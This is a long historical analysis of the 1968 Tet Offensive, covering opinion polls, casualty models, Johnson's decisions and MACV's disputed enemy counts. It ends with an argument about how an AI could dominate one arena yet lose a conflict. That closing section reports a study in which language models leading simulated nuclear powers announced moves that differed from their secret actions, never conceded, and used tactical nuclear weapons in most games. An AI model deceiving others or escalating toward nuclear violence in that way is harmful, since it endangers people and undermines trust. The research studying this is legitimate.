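| In view of events since, did the US make "a mistake sending troops to fight in Vietnam"? | No | 46% (7–12 December 1967) | 42% (1–6 February), 41% (22–27 February) | 40% (4–9 April) |
| Do you approve of the way Johnson "is handling the situation in Vietnam"? | Approve | 39% | – | 26% (after Tet, undated) |
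| Are you a hawk, who wants to "step up our military effort", or a dove, who wants to reduce it? | Hawk | 52% or more (December and January) | 60% (1–6 February) | 41% (undated) or 44% (4–9 April) |

Digital History gives 60 percent as the share of hawks before Tet, but Hagopian dates that figure to the first week of February, when the attacks had already begun. The share of hawks therefore peaked just after the fighting reached the cities, presumably because many people wanted to hit back, and then fell steeply.

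Tet seems to have made little difference to whether people thought the war was a mistake. The share who said it was not fell by four points between December 1967 and early February 1968, which is close to what chance alone can produce between two polls of about 1,500 people. In October 1967, 46 percent already called the war a mistake and 44 percent did not, before the autumn publicity drive briefly reversed the order. The share calling it a mistake rose by 13 points during 1967 and by only 9 between that December and the following autumn. Johnson's rating fell much further, losing a third of its value, although a majority had disapproved of his handling of the war as early as July 1967.

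These measures differ because they cover a past decision, a president's performance and what to do next. Mueller (1971), in *Trends in Popular Support for the Wars in Korea and Vietnam*, points out that someone can think the war was a mistake and still prefer escalation, or think it was right to enter and still want to leave. A man who thought Johnson should have invaded North Vietnam might well have told Gallup that it was a mistake to send troops and then restrict how they could fight. Gallup would then have counted him as a hawk, a critic of Johnson and an opponent of the war.

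Hagopian calls such people "frustrated hawks", and polls show that they existed. In the first week of February, 60 percent of Americans were hawks and 46 percent called the war a mistake. The total is 106 percent, so if Gallup put both questions to the same people, at least 6 percent gave both answers, and the real overlap was probably much larger. Teaching American History's *The Tet Offensive, January 1968* reports a Gallup poll from the previous November in which 59 percent wanted to continue the war. Of those, 55 percent, or about a third of all respondents, wanted a greater effort than Johnson was willing to make. As late as January 1971, according to Hagopian, 59 percent of Americans approved of renewed bombing of the North and 61 percent wanted the troops home by the end of the year, so at least a fifth wanted both.

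A local study that Hagopian cites found the same mood in Muncie, Indiana. After the attacks, newspaper editorials there called for a declaration of war on North Vietnam, and some readers' letters were even more militant. By the end of February, the town seemed largely to have forgotten the offensive.

In the polls, most people disliked what Johnson was doing but disagreed about the alternative. The best evidence that voters turned towards peace is that the share of hawks fell from more than half in late February to 41 or 44 percent in the spring, though answers to the "mistake" question hardly changed. Many hawks seem to have decided that if the government would not fight harder, it should get out. Johnson's speech may also have converted some of them, since the April poll came after it and Mueller found that a large group of Americans tended to follow the president on war policy. But the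 undated 41 percent figure probably comes from March, in which case most of the change came before the speech.

### Casualties and support

John Mueller, a political scientist, thought that particular events such as Tet had little effect on support for the war. He argued that it fell as casualties accumulated, quickly at first and then more slowly. Janda, in *Multiple Regression & Log Transformations*, reproduces his equation for Vietnam:

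Support (%) = 121.68 − 15.76 × log₁₀(total American casualties)

"Support" means the share who said the war was not a mistake, and "casualties" means all the Americans killed, wounded or missing by the date of the poll. Because the equation uses the logarithm of casualties, support falls by almost 16 points with each tenfold increase. The equation gives 74 percent support at 1,000 casualties, 59 percent at 10,000 and 43 percent at 100,000. Support falls by nearly 5 points when casualties rise from 10,000 to 20,000, but by less than 1 point when they rise from 100,000 to 110,000. Mueller suggested that people with doubts stop supporting a war early, leaving supporters whose minds are much harder to change.

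The equation accounts for 90 percent of the variation across 22 polls. Mueller's equation for the Korean War has almost the same slope, with support falling about 15 points for each tenfold increase in American casualties.

The formula predicts very little change in support for the war in early 1968. About 17,000 Americans had died in action by the end of 1967. January's deaths, and the more than 3,600 between the start of Tet and the end of March, brought the total to roughly 21,500. If the number of wounded grew in the same proportion, support should have fallen by 15.76 × log₁₀(21,500 ÷ 17,000), or about 1.6 points. In Gallup's polls it fell by 6 points between December and April, and 4 of those points were lost by the first week of February, before most of these deaths.

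Sidman and Norpoth (2012), in *Fighting to win*, refitted the equation using only deaths in action and got 82.26 − 9.63 × log₁₀(deaths). This gives support of 41.5 percent at 17,000 dead and 40.5 percent at 21,500. Both figures are close to what Gallup found in February and April, but well below the 46 percent it found in December. Tet may only have returned support to its long-run path after the publicity drive had temporarily raised it, as a defender of Mueller could argue, but Tet would still be the event that ended the recovery.

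Gartner and Segura (1998), in *War, casualties, and public opinion*, object to using the running total of casualties as the only measure of a war's human toll. A running total can never go down, so if support declines for any reason as a war goes on, it will appear closely related to total casualties. Another running total, such as the number of letters soldiers had sent home, might fit nearly as well. Mueller had recognised this problem. He replied that casualties mounted quickly in Korea and slowly in Vietnam, yet almost the same equation based on casualties fitted both wars, which was not true of an equation based on time. His reply is reasonable, but it rests on only two wars.

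Gartner and Segura find that recent casualties affected opinion when losses were accelerating, as they were in early 1968. The deaths caused by Tet could therefore have reduced support for the war, even though they added only modestly to the total.

Sidman and Norpoth go further and argue that support for the war depended on the prospect of victory. When they let support depend partly on its level the month before and added a separate term for Tet, the effect of casualties shrank by almost two-thirds. They estimate that Tet lowered support by 2.85 points at first and that each month's further loss was 80 percent of the previous month's, for a total of about 14 points in the long run. In Gallup's survey of late February 1968, which they also examined, about seven in ten of those who thought the United States was making progress supported the war, compared with two in ten of those who thought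 it was losing ground.

People who have turned against a war may be readier to say that it is going badly, which could explain part of that relationship. The 14 points also include the effect of anything else that lowered support after January 1968, such as Johnson's change of policy. The estimated loss was only about 5 points by the end of March, and the rest came after his speech, so it cannot have caused the speech.

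### Limits on the war before Tet

Officials had argued since before the main American build-up about how many casualties the public would accept. The RAND study *Casualties, Public Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War* (Lorell and Kelley, 1985) describes a National Security Council meeting in July 1965 at which George Ball, the under secretary of state, presented a chart on the Korean War. He warned that support for a war in Vietnam would fall as casualties rose, much as it had in Korea. His colleagues thought public support was strong and would stay strong because the cause was important. When RAND interviewed them in 1982, most could not remember the briefing.

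By 1967 Robert McNamara had come to a similar view. The military asked that spring for about 200,000 more men, but in July Johnson approved only about 50,000. The Pentagon Papers, as Lorell and Kelley report them, attribute the smaller figure to Johnson's reluctance to call up the reserves. McNamara's staff had warned that a call-up would create "irresistible domestic pressures for stronger action outside South Vietnam". At that point their main fear about the public was that hawks would demand an invasion of the North or even the use of nuclear weapons.

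In November 1967 McNamara recommended levelling off the American effort, stopping the bombing of the North and looking for ways to reduce American casualties. Johnson rejected the bombing halt and, in a memorandum of 18 December, declined to announce a policy of levelling off. But he wrote that for the moment he saw no basis for sending more troops than he had already approved, and he accepted the idea of a review to reduce casualties and shift more of the fighting to the South Vietnamese. Graham Cosmas writes in the Joint Chiefs' history of the war that Johnson and his advisers were taking "tentative steps" towards limiting the commitment before Tet.

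In March 1968, Johnson refused most of a request for about 200,000 more men, as he had done with a similar request in July 1967. At the time of the first refusal, 48 percent of Americans said the war was not a mistake, 7 points more than in late February 1968. Since he had refused when the war had more public support, a fall in support during Tet is not needed to explain why he refused again. The cut in the bombing is harder to explain as a repeat of an earlier decision, because he had rejected a bombing halt only weeks before the attacks.

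### The troop request and Clifford's review

The new request grew out of the emergency but was not only about Vietnam. On 9 February McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs for plans to reinforce Westmoreland. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 c* records that their assessment of 12 February "differed markedly" from the one Westmoreland had submitted 17 days earlier. Also on 12 February, in *68. Telegram From the Commander, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (Westmoreland)*, Westmoreland (1968) told his superiors that the first two phases of the enemy's campaign had failed and, at General Wheeler's prompting, asked for about 11,000 men.

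Wheeler worried about how few troops the United States had left for emergencies elsewhere, and he wanted Johnson to call up the reserves. According to Lorell and Kelley, the request for some 206,000 men that he brought back from Saigon was meant both to serve this aim and to cover a worst case in Vietnam. Many officials in Washington did not know this background and took the size of the request as a measure of how badly Tet had gone.

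Clark Clifford, the lawyer and longtime political adviser whom Johnson had put in charge of the review, was hawkish enough to have opposed McNamara's proposals the previous autumn. According to Hagopian, he thought the number of troops requested made little sense because it was too small to win the war and too large for a policy that was not changing. He suggested sending half a million men or none, then learned from questioning the Joint Chiefs that even half a million might not be enough.

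Papers from the Pentagon's civilian offices pushed Clifford in the same direction. The public affairs office wanted to refuse the request for more troops and end the frustration of pouring more men "into the endless pit". The systems analysis office compared the casualties expected under each strategy. Paul Warnke's international security affairs office predicted that approving the request would add billions to the budget and raise American casualties to 1,300 or 1,400 a month. As defiance of the draft and unrest in the cities grew, it saw a risk of "a domestic crisis of unprecedented proportions". Warnke's paper reportedly did much to convince Clifford that the policy had to change.

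These were mostly forecasts of how Americans would react to a larger war, and they went well beyond the small shift in answers to Gallup's "mistake" question. The Pentagon's civilian officials had feared the hawks a year earlier and now feared unrest at home, but they still opposed a large call-up. This suggests that their doubts about the war did not depend on a particular reading of public opinion.

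The military objected, and the report from Clifford's group left out the change of strategy, proposed a small troop increase and put off the larger decision. The group reported to Johnson on 4 March, nearly four weeks before his 31 March speech (LBJ Presidential Library, 2025), so Clifford's formal advice did not settle the matter. His personal influence in the following weeks probably mattered more.

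### The leak, the primary and the gold crisis

RallyPoint's *Wheeler says Westmoreland will need more troops* blames a disgruntled member of the White House staff for leaking the request to the press. After the story appeared on 10 March, a hostile Congress questioned Secretary of State Dean Rusk for 11 hours over two days.

Johnson was not on the ballot in the New Hampshire primary of 12 March, but the state's Democratic organisation campaigned hard for voters to write in his name. Eugene McCarthy still won more than 40 percent of the vote and most of the delegates.

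Hagopian, citing a study by Richard Scammon and Ben Wattenberg, says that most of McCarthy's voters in the primary were hawks who thought Johnson was escalating too slowly. If that is right, voters who wanted faster escalation helped to push Johnson towards negotiations, because the result looked like a surge of support for peace and he had to deal with it as his party and his rivals understood it. The primary is therefore good evidence that Johnson was in political danger, but it doesn't reliably show what voters wanted him to do in Vietnam.

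The financial crisis peaked the same week. The United States had promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. It was also paying for the war and Johnson's domestic programmes without raising taxes, and more dollars were leaving the country than returning. As doubts about the dollar grew, buyers rushed for gold, and the London gold market closed on 15 March. Hagopian attributes the crisis largely to the deficits the war had caused. Sending another 200,000 men would have increased those deficits.

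The plans for a call-up shrank over the next two weeks. On 14 March Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, proposed sending whatever forces were available and needed for the emergency while the government's ablest people restudied the war, according to the Office of the Historian's *125. Memorandum for the Record* (1968). The Office of the Historian's *130. Editorial Note* shows Clifford still stressing the need the next day to call up 98,000 reservists in two groups. By 22 March, according to Lorell and Kelley, Johnson had tentatively decided on 62,000 reservists and only 13,500 more troops for Vietnam. On 30 March he agreed not to announce a call-up, except for medical and other specialised units. The Office of the Historian's *167. Editorial Note* quotes him telling his advisers, "I'm just worn down on it."

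This timing fits the view that money mattered. The planned call-up fell by more than a third in the week after the gold market closed, and the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume VI, Vietnam, January-August 1968* lists Henry Fowler, the treasury secretary, among those at Johnson's lunch meeting on 22 March. But the primary and Kennedy's entry into the race came within days of the gold crisis, so we can't tell from the dates alone which of these events changed Johnson's mind.

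### The Wise Men and the speech

Most of the Wise Men advised Johnson to de-escalate when they met on 25 and 26 March 1968. A similar group had backed his policy almost unanimously in early November 1967. Before that earlier meeting, Rostow proposed in *376. Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that the group be asked whether the United States should "in one way or another get out of Vietnam", and how to unite Americans behind the war.

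Those involved later gave different reasons for the Wise Men's change of advice. Walt Rostow, who still supported the war, said they were thinking about American politics and not about Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, Rostow's predecessor as national security adviser, had summed up the group's views for Johnson. He cited the "terrible surprise" of the offensive and the lack of real improvement in the South Vietnamese countryside. Ball recalled a feeling that the country could not go on losing people for another five years. Rostow's account implies that the Wise Men were responding to voters, while Bundy's suggests that they had learned something about the war itself and might have changed their advice even if the public had stayed calm.

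The meeting upset Johnson, who asked to hear the briefings that the group had received. Clifford said later that it had served his purpose and "really shook the President". But Johnson had tentatively settled on 13,500 troops by 22 March, before the meeting, so the Wise Men cannot have caused that decision. They probably had more influence on the bombing. In the days after the meeting, Clifford and Rusk pressed Johnson to announce a pause and a new offer of talks. Lorell and Kelley say that Johnson and his advisers did not expect Hanoi to accept, but thought he had to make a dramatic proposal to restore some unity at home.

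In his memoirs, Johnson gave four reasons for refusing the larger reinforcement: a new communist offensive seemed unlikely, the South Vietnamese army was improving, serious financial problems were emerging, and public support continued to decline. The first two suggest that he thought the extra men were less necessary than they had seemed in February, although he was wrong about the first, as the communists attacked again in May. He wrote that his biggest worry had been "the divisiveness and pessimism at home". He had an obvious reason to stress national unity when explaining an unpopular retreat, but the advice he received in March was about the same problem.

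Johnson could have refused the request for more troops and cut back the bombing without retiring, so his decision not to run again needs a partly separate explanation. Teaching American History describes him as exhausted and seeing little chance of achieving much even if he won. The war and the primary also made a campaign less attractive.

### Telling the explanations apart

Lorell and Kelley conclude that declining public support was the critical factor, and many of the former officials they interviewed 14 years later agreed. People who had chosen the war in 1965 may have found it easier to say that the public had lost patience than that their strategy had failed. The study was also part of an Air Force project on weapons that would keep American soldiers out of combat, so Lorell and Kelley had an interest in the political damage that casualties cause.

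The Council on Foreign Relations takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that public opinion seldom compels a president to act in foreign affairs and that many Americans would have approved if Johnson had escalated the war after Tet. Even in late 1968, fewer than 20 percent of Americans favoured withdrawal. In this account, Johnson accepted what his advisers had increasingly been telling him, that he could not win without unacceptable sacrifices.

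Voters did not force Johnson to negotiate. Polls taken before his 31 March speech show that they were still divided between fighting harder and fighting less. But they probably made it very hard for him to continue as before, since both hawks and doves were unhappy with him. His advisers then had a great deal of influence over which way he turned. Money and the reserves had already made a large escalation unattractive, and the gold crisis made it more so.

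Cost explains Johnson's refusal of Wheeler's troop request much better than it explains the rest of the speech. Moving the bombing elsewhere did not save money, and the war went on growing for months. Even after Congress passed the tax increase that summer, Johnson did not send the men. This suggests a shortage of revenue was not the only obstacle, although by then the Paris talks had begun and a large reinforcement would have been harder to justify.

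Better evidence would have to come from records made before 31 March. If voters were decisive, Johnson and his staff should have cited polls or the primary when they cut the troop numbers between 15 and 22 March. If money was decisive, they should have discussed Treasury estimates of each option's effect on the dollar in the same discussions and changed the numbers in response. The dated drafts of the speech would be the most useful documents for judging the Wise Men's influence. If the draft of 24 March already included a cut in the bombing, that would mean they had only confirmed Johnson's choice, but if the cut first appeared on the 27th or later, that would suggest they had helped him make it.

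## What American commanders measured and what they missed

Kissinger's remark that the Americans fought a military war and their opponents a political one suggests a simple explanation for Johnson's retreat. American commanders counted dead soldiers, and they lost because they did not know that the real contest was political. This explanation can be checked against the large record that the CIA, MACV and the White House left of what they knew at the time.

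### The body count and the crossover point

MACV could not show progress on a map, because its troops seldom stayed on the ground they had fought over. According to *The Tet Offensive*, Westmoreland relied mainly on the body count, the number of enemy dead that his units reported. He hoped to reach the crossover point, at which the result of a simple sum would turn negative:

Change in enemy strength = recruits in the South + arrivals from the North − losses

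If the result stayed negative, Hanoi would eventually have to stop.

Westmoreland believed he had reached this point in March 1967, but at a meeting in April he still asked for more troops. According to *Crossover Points*, Johnson asked him, "When we add divisions, can't the enemy add divisions?" and wanted to know where it would end. Westmoreland replied that with a total of 565,000 men he could win in perhaps three more years, possibly longer, and that another 100,000 might save a year.

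Johnson had found the weakness in the calculation. Hanoi decided how many men to send south, and it could also reduce its losses by fighting less often. The CIA's *The Vietnamese Communists' Will to Persist* (August 1966) had raised the same problem. It estimated that at least 38,000 North Vietnamese troops were in the South and projected 75,000 by mid-1967, from a country of about 18 million people. It also projected that communist losses would rise from 80,000–90,000 in 1965 to 105,000–120,000 in 1966. It judged that the Viet Cong would probably be unable to replace their own losses in 1967, but that North Vietnam could make up the difference. The Viet Cong could therefore pass their crossover point without bringing the end of the war any closer.

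Even a perfect body count would have measured only part of Hanoi's losses. Its leaders' willingness to continue also depended on what they hoped to win and how long they thought the Americans would keep fighting. The CIA analysts wrote that the communists had beaten France by working "more on French will than on French strategic capabilities", while the French army in Indochina remained largely intact. The analysts thought Hanoi hoped to wear down American will in the same way.

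Seventeen months before Tet, American officials had a written analysis of how the war could be lost through declining public support at home. But the analysts judged that Hanoi almost certainly overestimated the strength of American opposition to the war and was drawing false parallels with France. That judgment may have been right in 1966, but it made the danger seem remote.

### The dispute over enemy strength

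Attrition also required a reliable count of surviving enemy forces. In May 1967 MACV put communist strength in the South at 292,000. That total included 112,760 irregulars, mostly part-time guerrillas and village militiamen. According to Harold Ford's history, published by the CIA, MACV had not changed the irregulars figure in over a year and a half of fighting, and it was based on a rough guess from early 1962.

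Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who worked from captured documents, thought the true total was about twice MACV's. Many of his colleagues also thought MACV's figure was much too low. In July 1967, Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran MACV's count, told one of them that he shared their estimate of 500,000 but could not accept it officially because the limit of 300,000 was "a command position".

Senior officials told one another why the limit mattered. General Abrams warned that reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from a higher number. Robert Komer, who ran the American programme to win over the countryside, objected that counting the irregulars would produce "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000". Their worry was reasonable, because a more thorough count would have made the enemy appear to grow even if it had not. But they could have explained that to the public, and chose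 instead to keep the number down.

In September the CIA sent George Carver, its director's special assistant for Vietnam, to Saigon to reach an agreement. On 10 September he cabled that MACV was "stonewalling, obviously under orders". Four days later he accepted a total of 249,000, which left out the village militias and listed 85,000 political cadres separately.

A draft of the national intelligence estimate followed, and Adams attacked it in a memorandum of 9 November, the CIA's *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967). He wrote that the draft "encourages self delusion" and went through its categories one by one.

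| Group | Draft estimate, November 1967 | Adams's view |
|---|---|---|
| Regular troops | 118,000 | Probably too low (he gave no figure) |
| Administrative and supply troops | At least 35,000–40,000 | Perhaps double |
| Guerrillas | 70,000–90,000 | Upper limit of at least 120,000 |
| Village self-defence militias | No figure | About 120,000, from a draft MACV study |
| Political cadres | No figure | At least 100,000 |

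The draft's figures add up to between 223,000 and 248,000. Adams's add up to roughly 530,000, even without raising the number of regular troops. Militiamen and political cadres make up about three-quarters of the difference, so the two sides disagreed more about whom to count than about how many people worked for the Viet Cong.

MACV's officers argued that the militias had no military significance. Even after giving way in Saigon, Carver protested that the Viet Cong "not infrequently" gave irregulars combat tasks. MACV also used a looser standard for counting enemy dead than for counting living enemies, since its figure for enemy killed in the first month of Tet included political cadres and civilians.

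MACV then announced that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000, and it lowered its classified estimate to 235,000. One CIA officer called a draft of the announcement "one of the greatest snow jobs since Potemkin constructed his village". *The Tet Offensive* describes a revision from almost 300,000 to 235,000 in December. MACV had changed what it counted, so it is impossible to tell from the totals alone how much of the fall was real.

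In a 1975 article in Harper's magazine, Adams accused military intelligence of deliberately underestimating the enemy. Carver replied that the communists' inability to follow up their attacks at Tet showed that the agreed figures had been "essentially in the right ball park". R. Jack Smith, who had headed the CIA's analysis, said the evidence for the higher figures was too "spongy" to insist on.

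Carver's reply is weak because the communists did follow up with months of heavy fighting. Smith had a better point, since Adams was extrapolating from incomplete documents. But uncertain evidence was a reason to give a wide range, and MACV had instead imposed a ceiling. MACV's own officers provided some of the most damaging evidence. Colonel Daniel Graham, who had defended the 300,000 figure in Saigon, later admitted that "of course" he had not believed it.

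This supports Adams's charge that MACV held the numbers down for political reasons. It does not show that MACV fooled President Johnson, who knew there was a problem with the old figures because Walt Rostow had told him that the press might "latch on to previous underestimate". The low count also did not make the offensive impossible to foresee, since the 84,000 attackers amounted to little more than a third of even MACV's lowest total.

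### Warnings before the attack

On 21 November 1967 a small group at the CIA's Saigon station, led by the analyst Bob Layton, warned that Hanoi seemed to be preparing an all-out effort for 1968. The group expected sabotage inside the main cities combined with military attacks from outside. This was probably the report that *The Tet Offensive* calls "The Big Gamble" and describes as "a collection of scraps" rather than a formal estimate. According to Ford's account in the CIA history, the format was odd because Rostow had asked only for a list of earlier reports, and Layton's group added its own conclusions.

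In a longer paper on 8 December, Layton wrote that the coming campaign would in all likelihood "determine the future direction of the war". He thought the communists had set themselves "unattainable ends" but might still hurt their enemies enough to gain from the attempt. He also saw that it might suit Hanoi to use its forces fully "before attrition renders such an attempt impossible". On this reasoning, the decline MACV was reporting gave Hanoi a motive to attack soon, whereas MACV took it as evidence that a nationwide attack was beyond the enemy's means.

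The same day, CIA headquarters distributed its own study, which concluded that the communists felt no need to change their methods and would try to hang on. A week later, Carver sent Layton's paper to Rostow with a note saying that the paper's assumptions seemed questionable from Washington.

In a 1991 book on the intelligence failure, the political scientist James Wirtz argues that the Americans had collected enough information but misread it. In his account, people judge new evidence by what they already believe, often by comparing it with a dramatic past event. Even without a political motive, they accept what fits, dismiss the rest, and make up their minds too early.

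The reaction at CIA headquarters supports Wirtz. Most of the Vietnam analysts there thought that MACV was undercounting the enemy, and they had less reason than Westmoreland to defend his promises. Yet almost all of them rejected Layton's warning. Political pressure is a much weaker explanation for that rejection than for the dispute over enemy numbers.

Hanoi's plan was also bad, which may explain the American failure to anticipate it as much as any bias does. Westmoreland's intelligence chief later said the plan was "so preposterous" that even if he had known exactly what was coming, he probably could not have convinced anybody. The analysts were right that the communists could not take and hold the cities, but wrong to conclude that Hanoi would not try.

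By January Westmoreland expected a large offensive, but he thought it would fall mainly on the northern provinces. When the shelling of Khe Sanh began, he and his staff took it as confirmation. American troops had captured orders for Viet Cong forces to "take over towns and cities" and move towards liberating the capital, but the intelligence staff treated such plans as a diversion from Khe Sanh. Wirtz thinks Hanoi deliberately encouraged this misreading, but this part of his argument assumes the siege was a ruse, which is disputed.

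On 25 January the National Security Agency, which intercepted enemy communications, issued an alert about a coordinated offensive. It could not identify the offensive's size or targets, partly because the Viet Cong's local and irregular forces, which MACV had struggled to count, seldom used radios. General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the area around Saigon, also studied radio traffic and believed that MACV was underestimating those local forces. He persuaded Westmoreland to bring troops back towards the capital, which raised the number of American combat battalions protecting it to about 27. Ford thinks this and the other late precautions saved Saigon from disaster.

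The intelligence agencies' own review, finished in June 1968, found that estimates of enemy losses and recruitment, reports of low morale, and a long series of enemy defeats had "degraded our image of the enemy". The review did not mention Carver's dismissive note.

An earlier warning in Washington might not have changed the fighting much, but it would have given Johnson time to prepare the public. In his memoirs he claimed he had "agreed heartily" with Layton's December paper. If so, he expected a major attack and still let his officials keep promising success. Ford doubts the claim, because hardly anyone seemed more confident than Johnson at the start of 1968.

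### The publicity campaign of 1967

Johnson knew that he was also fighting for public opinion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *When General William Westmoreland Said the “End Begins to Come Into View”* describes how, in the autumn of 1967, he tried to shore up public support for the war instead of scaling it back or expanding it.

Johnson had started trying to build public support for the war before the polls turned. From the summer of 1967 a White House group under Rostow worked on this, and it involved the CIA. George Allen, Carver's deputy, called its sessions "the most distasteful and depressing meetings of my bureaucratic career". In September Rostow asked the agency for a study that listed only favourable developments. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, sent one with a note protesting that it did not give a true picture. According to Allen, Rostow removed the note and gave the study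 to Johnson. If Allen's account is right, the effort to persuade the public was also distorting what the president read.

Westmoreland gave the campaign's best-known speech at the National Press Club on 21 November, the same day as Layton's first warning. He said that the war had reached a point "where the end begins to come into view". As evidence, he said that the enemy had not won a major battle in more than a year and that its strength was steadily declining. The dispute over numbers had become so bitter because the figures that MACV used to judge attrition were now also being used to persuade voters. Komer warned Carver that publishing a much larger total would "undo everything we've been trying to accomplish".

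The campaign brought a small recovery in the polls, but it tied Johnson's credibility to a claim that Hanoi could disprove in one night. If Westmoreland had said in November that the enemy was preparing a desperate attack and would probably fail, the same events would have made him look well informed. The casualties would still have shocked Americans, so nobody can say how much the promises contributed to the later fall in Johnson's approval. Mockery of the promises began quickly. On 6 February the humorist Art Buchwald published a column in which General Custer announces that the Battle of the Little Bighorn has "just turned the corner".

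### Not seeing, measuring badly and being unable to win

The Americans lost the real contest in 1967 and 1968 because they overlooked parts of it, measured other parts badly, and could not win others even though they saw them.

American commanders did not see that the cities had become targets. In December 1967 CIA headquarters dismissed the evidence that Hanoi was preparing to fight for them. On 31 January 1968, with Viet Cong troops in the middle of Saigon, the agency still suggested in its situation summary that the attacks might be preparation for operations around Khe Sanh. This misjudgment lasted only days, so it can explain the surprise but not the decisions of late March.

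American commanders aimed to break Hanoi's political will through attrition, but they measured that will badly. In 1967 Westmoreland judged his progress by counting bodies and estimating enemy strength. Those figures proved weak on 25 March 1968, when General William DePuy told the Wise Men that the enemy had suffered a crushing defeat. Arthur Goldberg, a jurist and diplomat, compared MACV's claims of enemy killed and wounded with its estimate of enemy strength and saw that hardly anyone should be left. "Who, then, are we fighting?" he asked. With two wounded for each of the 45,000 enemy dead that MACV claimed, the communists would have lost 135,000 of their 235,000 men in the first month alone.

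Johnson saw the danger of losing American public support but could not prevent it. The 1967 campaign raised his approval by only a few points for a few weeks. On 2 February 1968, while the first attacks were still going on, he predicted that the communists would not "achieve a psychological victory" once Americans knew the facts, but his approval fell anyway. Braestrup would object that Johnson could have done better by explaining himself, and a more candid president might have lost less support. But candour would not have given him what both hawks and doves wanted from him, which was a way to end the war on terms he could accept.

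These failures call for different remedies. A good warning can help a side that has overlooked an arena, if its leaders listen, and a better measure can help a side that is misjudging its progress. Neither does much for a side that cannot win in the arena that matters, though either can give it reason to reduce its aims sooner.

Hanoi's leaders also misjudged how people in the southern cities would respond to the attacks. MACV at least had critics in the CIA who challenged its figures and kept their jobs, while some of Le Duan's likely critics were under arrest.

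## The case that an AI could win one contest and lose the one that matters

The Americans won most of the battles of 1968 but didn't get the result they were fighting for. An AI could fail similarly if it dominated one kind of contest but another kind decided the conflict. Nobody seems to have published this argument using Tet as the model, so the version below is a reconstruction.

Feffer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity*, comes fairly close. He lists Vietnam among the wars in which American technology failed to beat a poorer enemy and applies the lesson to military AI in Iran. But he does not mention Tet, and he blames the people in charge more than the machines. An opinion piece in The Hill, *No, AI will not win the next war*, traces the Pentagon's faith in AI to its long habit of seeking technological "offsets" against more numerous enemies. It warns that the Pentagon,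 in its enthusiasm, may overlook the enduring realities of warfare.

### The argument

1. An AI is strongest at tasks where it can practise many times and measure its success.
2. Conflicts often turn on things that are harder to practise or measure, such as whether people consent to the result, whether they accept the winner as legitimate, and which side persists longer.
3. A weaker side can move a conflict into one of these other arenas.
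4. Skill in the first arena does not guarantee that the AI will recognise another one as decisive.
5. An AI could therefore keep winning the contest it is good at and still lose the conflict.

The AI in this argument might be working for a government or a company, or pursuing its own goal. The conclusion is only that such a defeat is possible, so the premises can be modest. Showing that it is likely would require evidence that capable AI systems usually overlook the decisive contest. Overlooking that contest is also only one of the three ways the Americans failed, and the argument doesn't cover the other two. An AI might recognize the decisive contest but measure it badly or be unable to win it.

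### Tasks that an AI can practise

Machine learning needs many examples or attempts and a way to score them. Carafano concluded from this in *Why Artificial Intelligence Might Not Win a War* (2021) that AI would be of rather limited use in battle. He wrote that a computer can learn to manage traffic from commuters' past behaviour, but that an event like the 9/11 attacks is "a data set of one".

His forecast now looks too pessimistic about battle. According to Feffer, an AI system in a US Air Force targeting exercise in January 2026 was more than 100 times faster than its human counterpart and scored 97 percent for "tactical viability", against the human's 48 percent. The figures deserve some caution because Feffer does not describe the exercise, but targeting is a task that planners can set repeatedly and mark each time.

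Carafano's reasoning applies better to the politics of a war. Nobody can rerun March 1968 with a different speech and see what happens to Johnson's approval rating. But some political skills can be measured and practised. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, found the models it compared more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

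### What settles a conflict

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power (the ability to change one's surroundings) and argue that intelligence does not convert directly into power. This supports the idea that an AI could be brilliant and still not get its way. But the United States had enormous power in Vietnam. It could move half a million men across the Pacific and bomb three countries, yet it could not make southerners loyal to Saigon or keep Americans willing to support the war. The Tet comparison therefore also depends on the gap between power and consent, which their distinction does not cover.

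The end of the American war in Vietnam shows how much can depend on persistence. *From Vietnam to Iran* (Asselin, 2026) describes the private promises Nixon made to get both Vietnamese governments to sign the Paris agreement. He offered Hanoi $3.25 billion in reconstruction aid, and he promised Saigon continued support and fierce retaliation if Hanoi broke the terms. These personal guarantees were good only while Nixon was in office. Because of the Watergate scandal and new limits imposed by Congress, the United States kept neither promise. It still had the bombers in 1975, but its government was no longer politically able to use them.

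Other conflicts do end on the battlefield. Feffer's own example is Azerbaijan, which used drones to defeat Armenia in a six-week war in 2020 and took part of Nagorno-Karabakh after decades of deadlock. North Vietnam also won its final victory in 1975 by conquest with a regular army, although American politics had helped make that possible. An AI strong enough in battle might sometimes win before anyone could move the contest off the battlefield.

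Tet is also an awkward example of a weaker side deliberately moving a conflict. The Los Angeles Times' *How the U.S. ‘Goliath’ can win against its ‘David’ adversaries* (2018) says North Vietnam "stumbled into" a costly strategy that won the war. This fits the evidence that Hanoi expected to win in South Vietnam and did not foresee how a failed attack would affect Americans. The argument would still hold if its third premise were only that a conflict can move, whether or not anyone intends it to. That version may be more worrying for the stronger side, because no analyst, human or machine, could have found a plan to win by losing battles when Hanoi had none.

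### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have put language models in charge of simulated countries, which gives some evidence about what the models attend to in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

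The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest action was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 percent of decisions. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games.

The rules of Payne's game encouraged this behaviour, which weakens the comparison with Westmoreland. Whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Some leaders' instructions also included a warning that they would lose their allies or confirm their country's decline if they backed down. No score recorded public support. In one scenario, the leader learned that the enemy was backing internal opposition and preparing a coup, but territory still decided the winner. The models could not lose public support in the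 game, so the results cannot show whether they would have noticed losing it.

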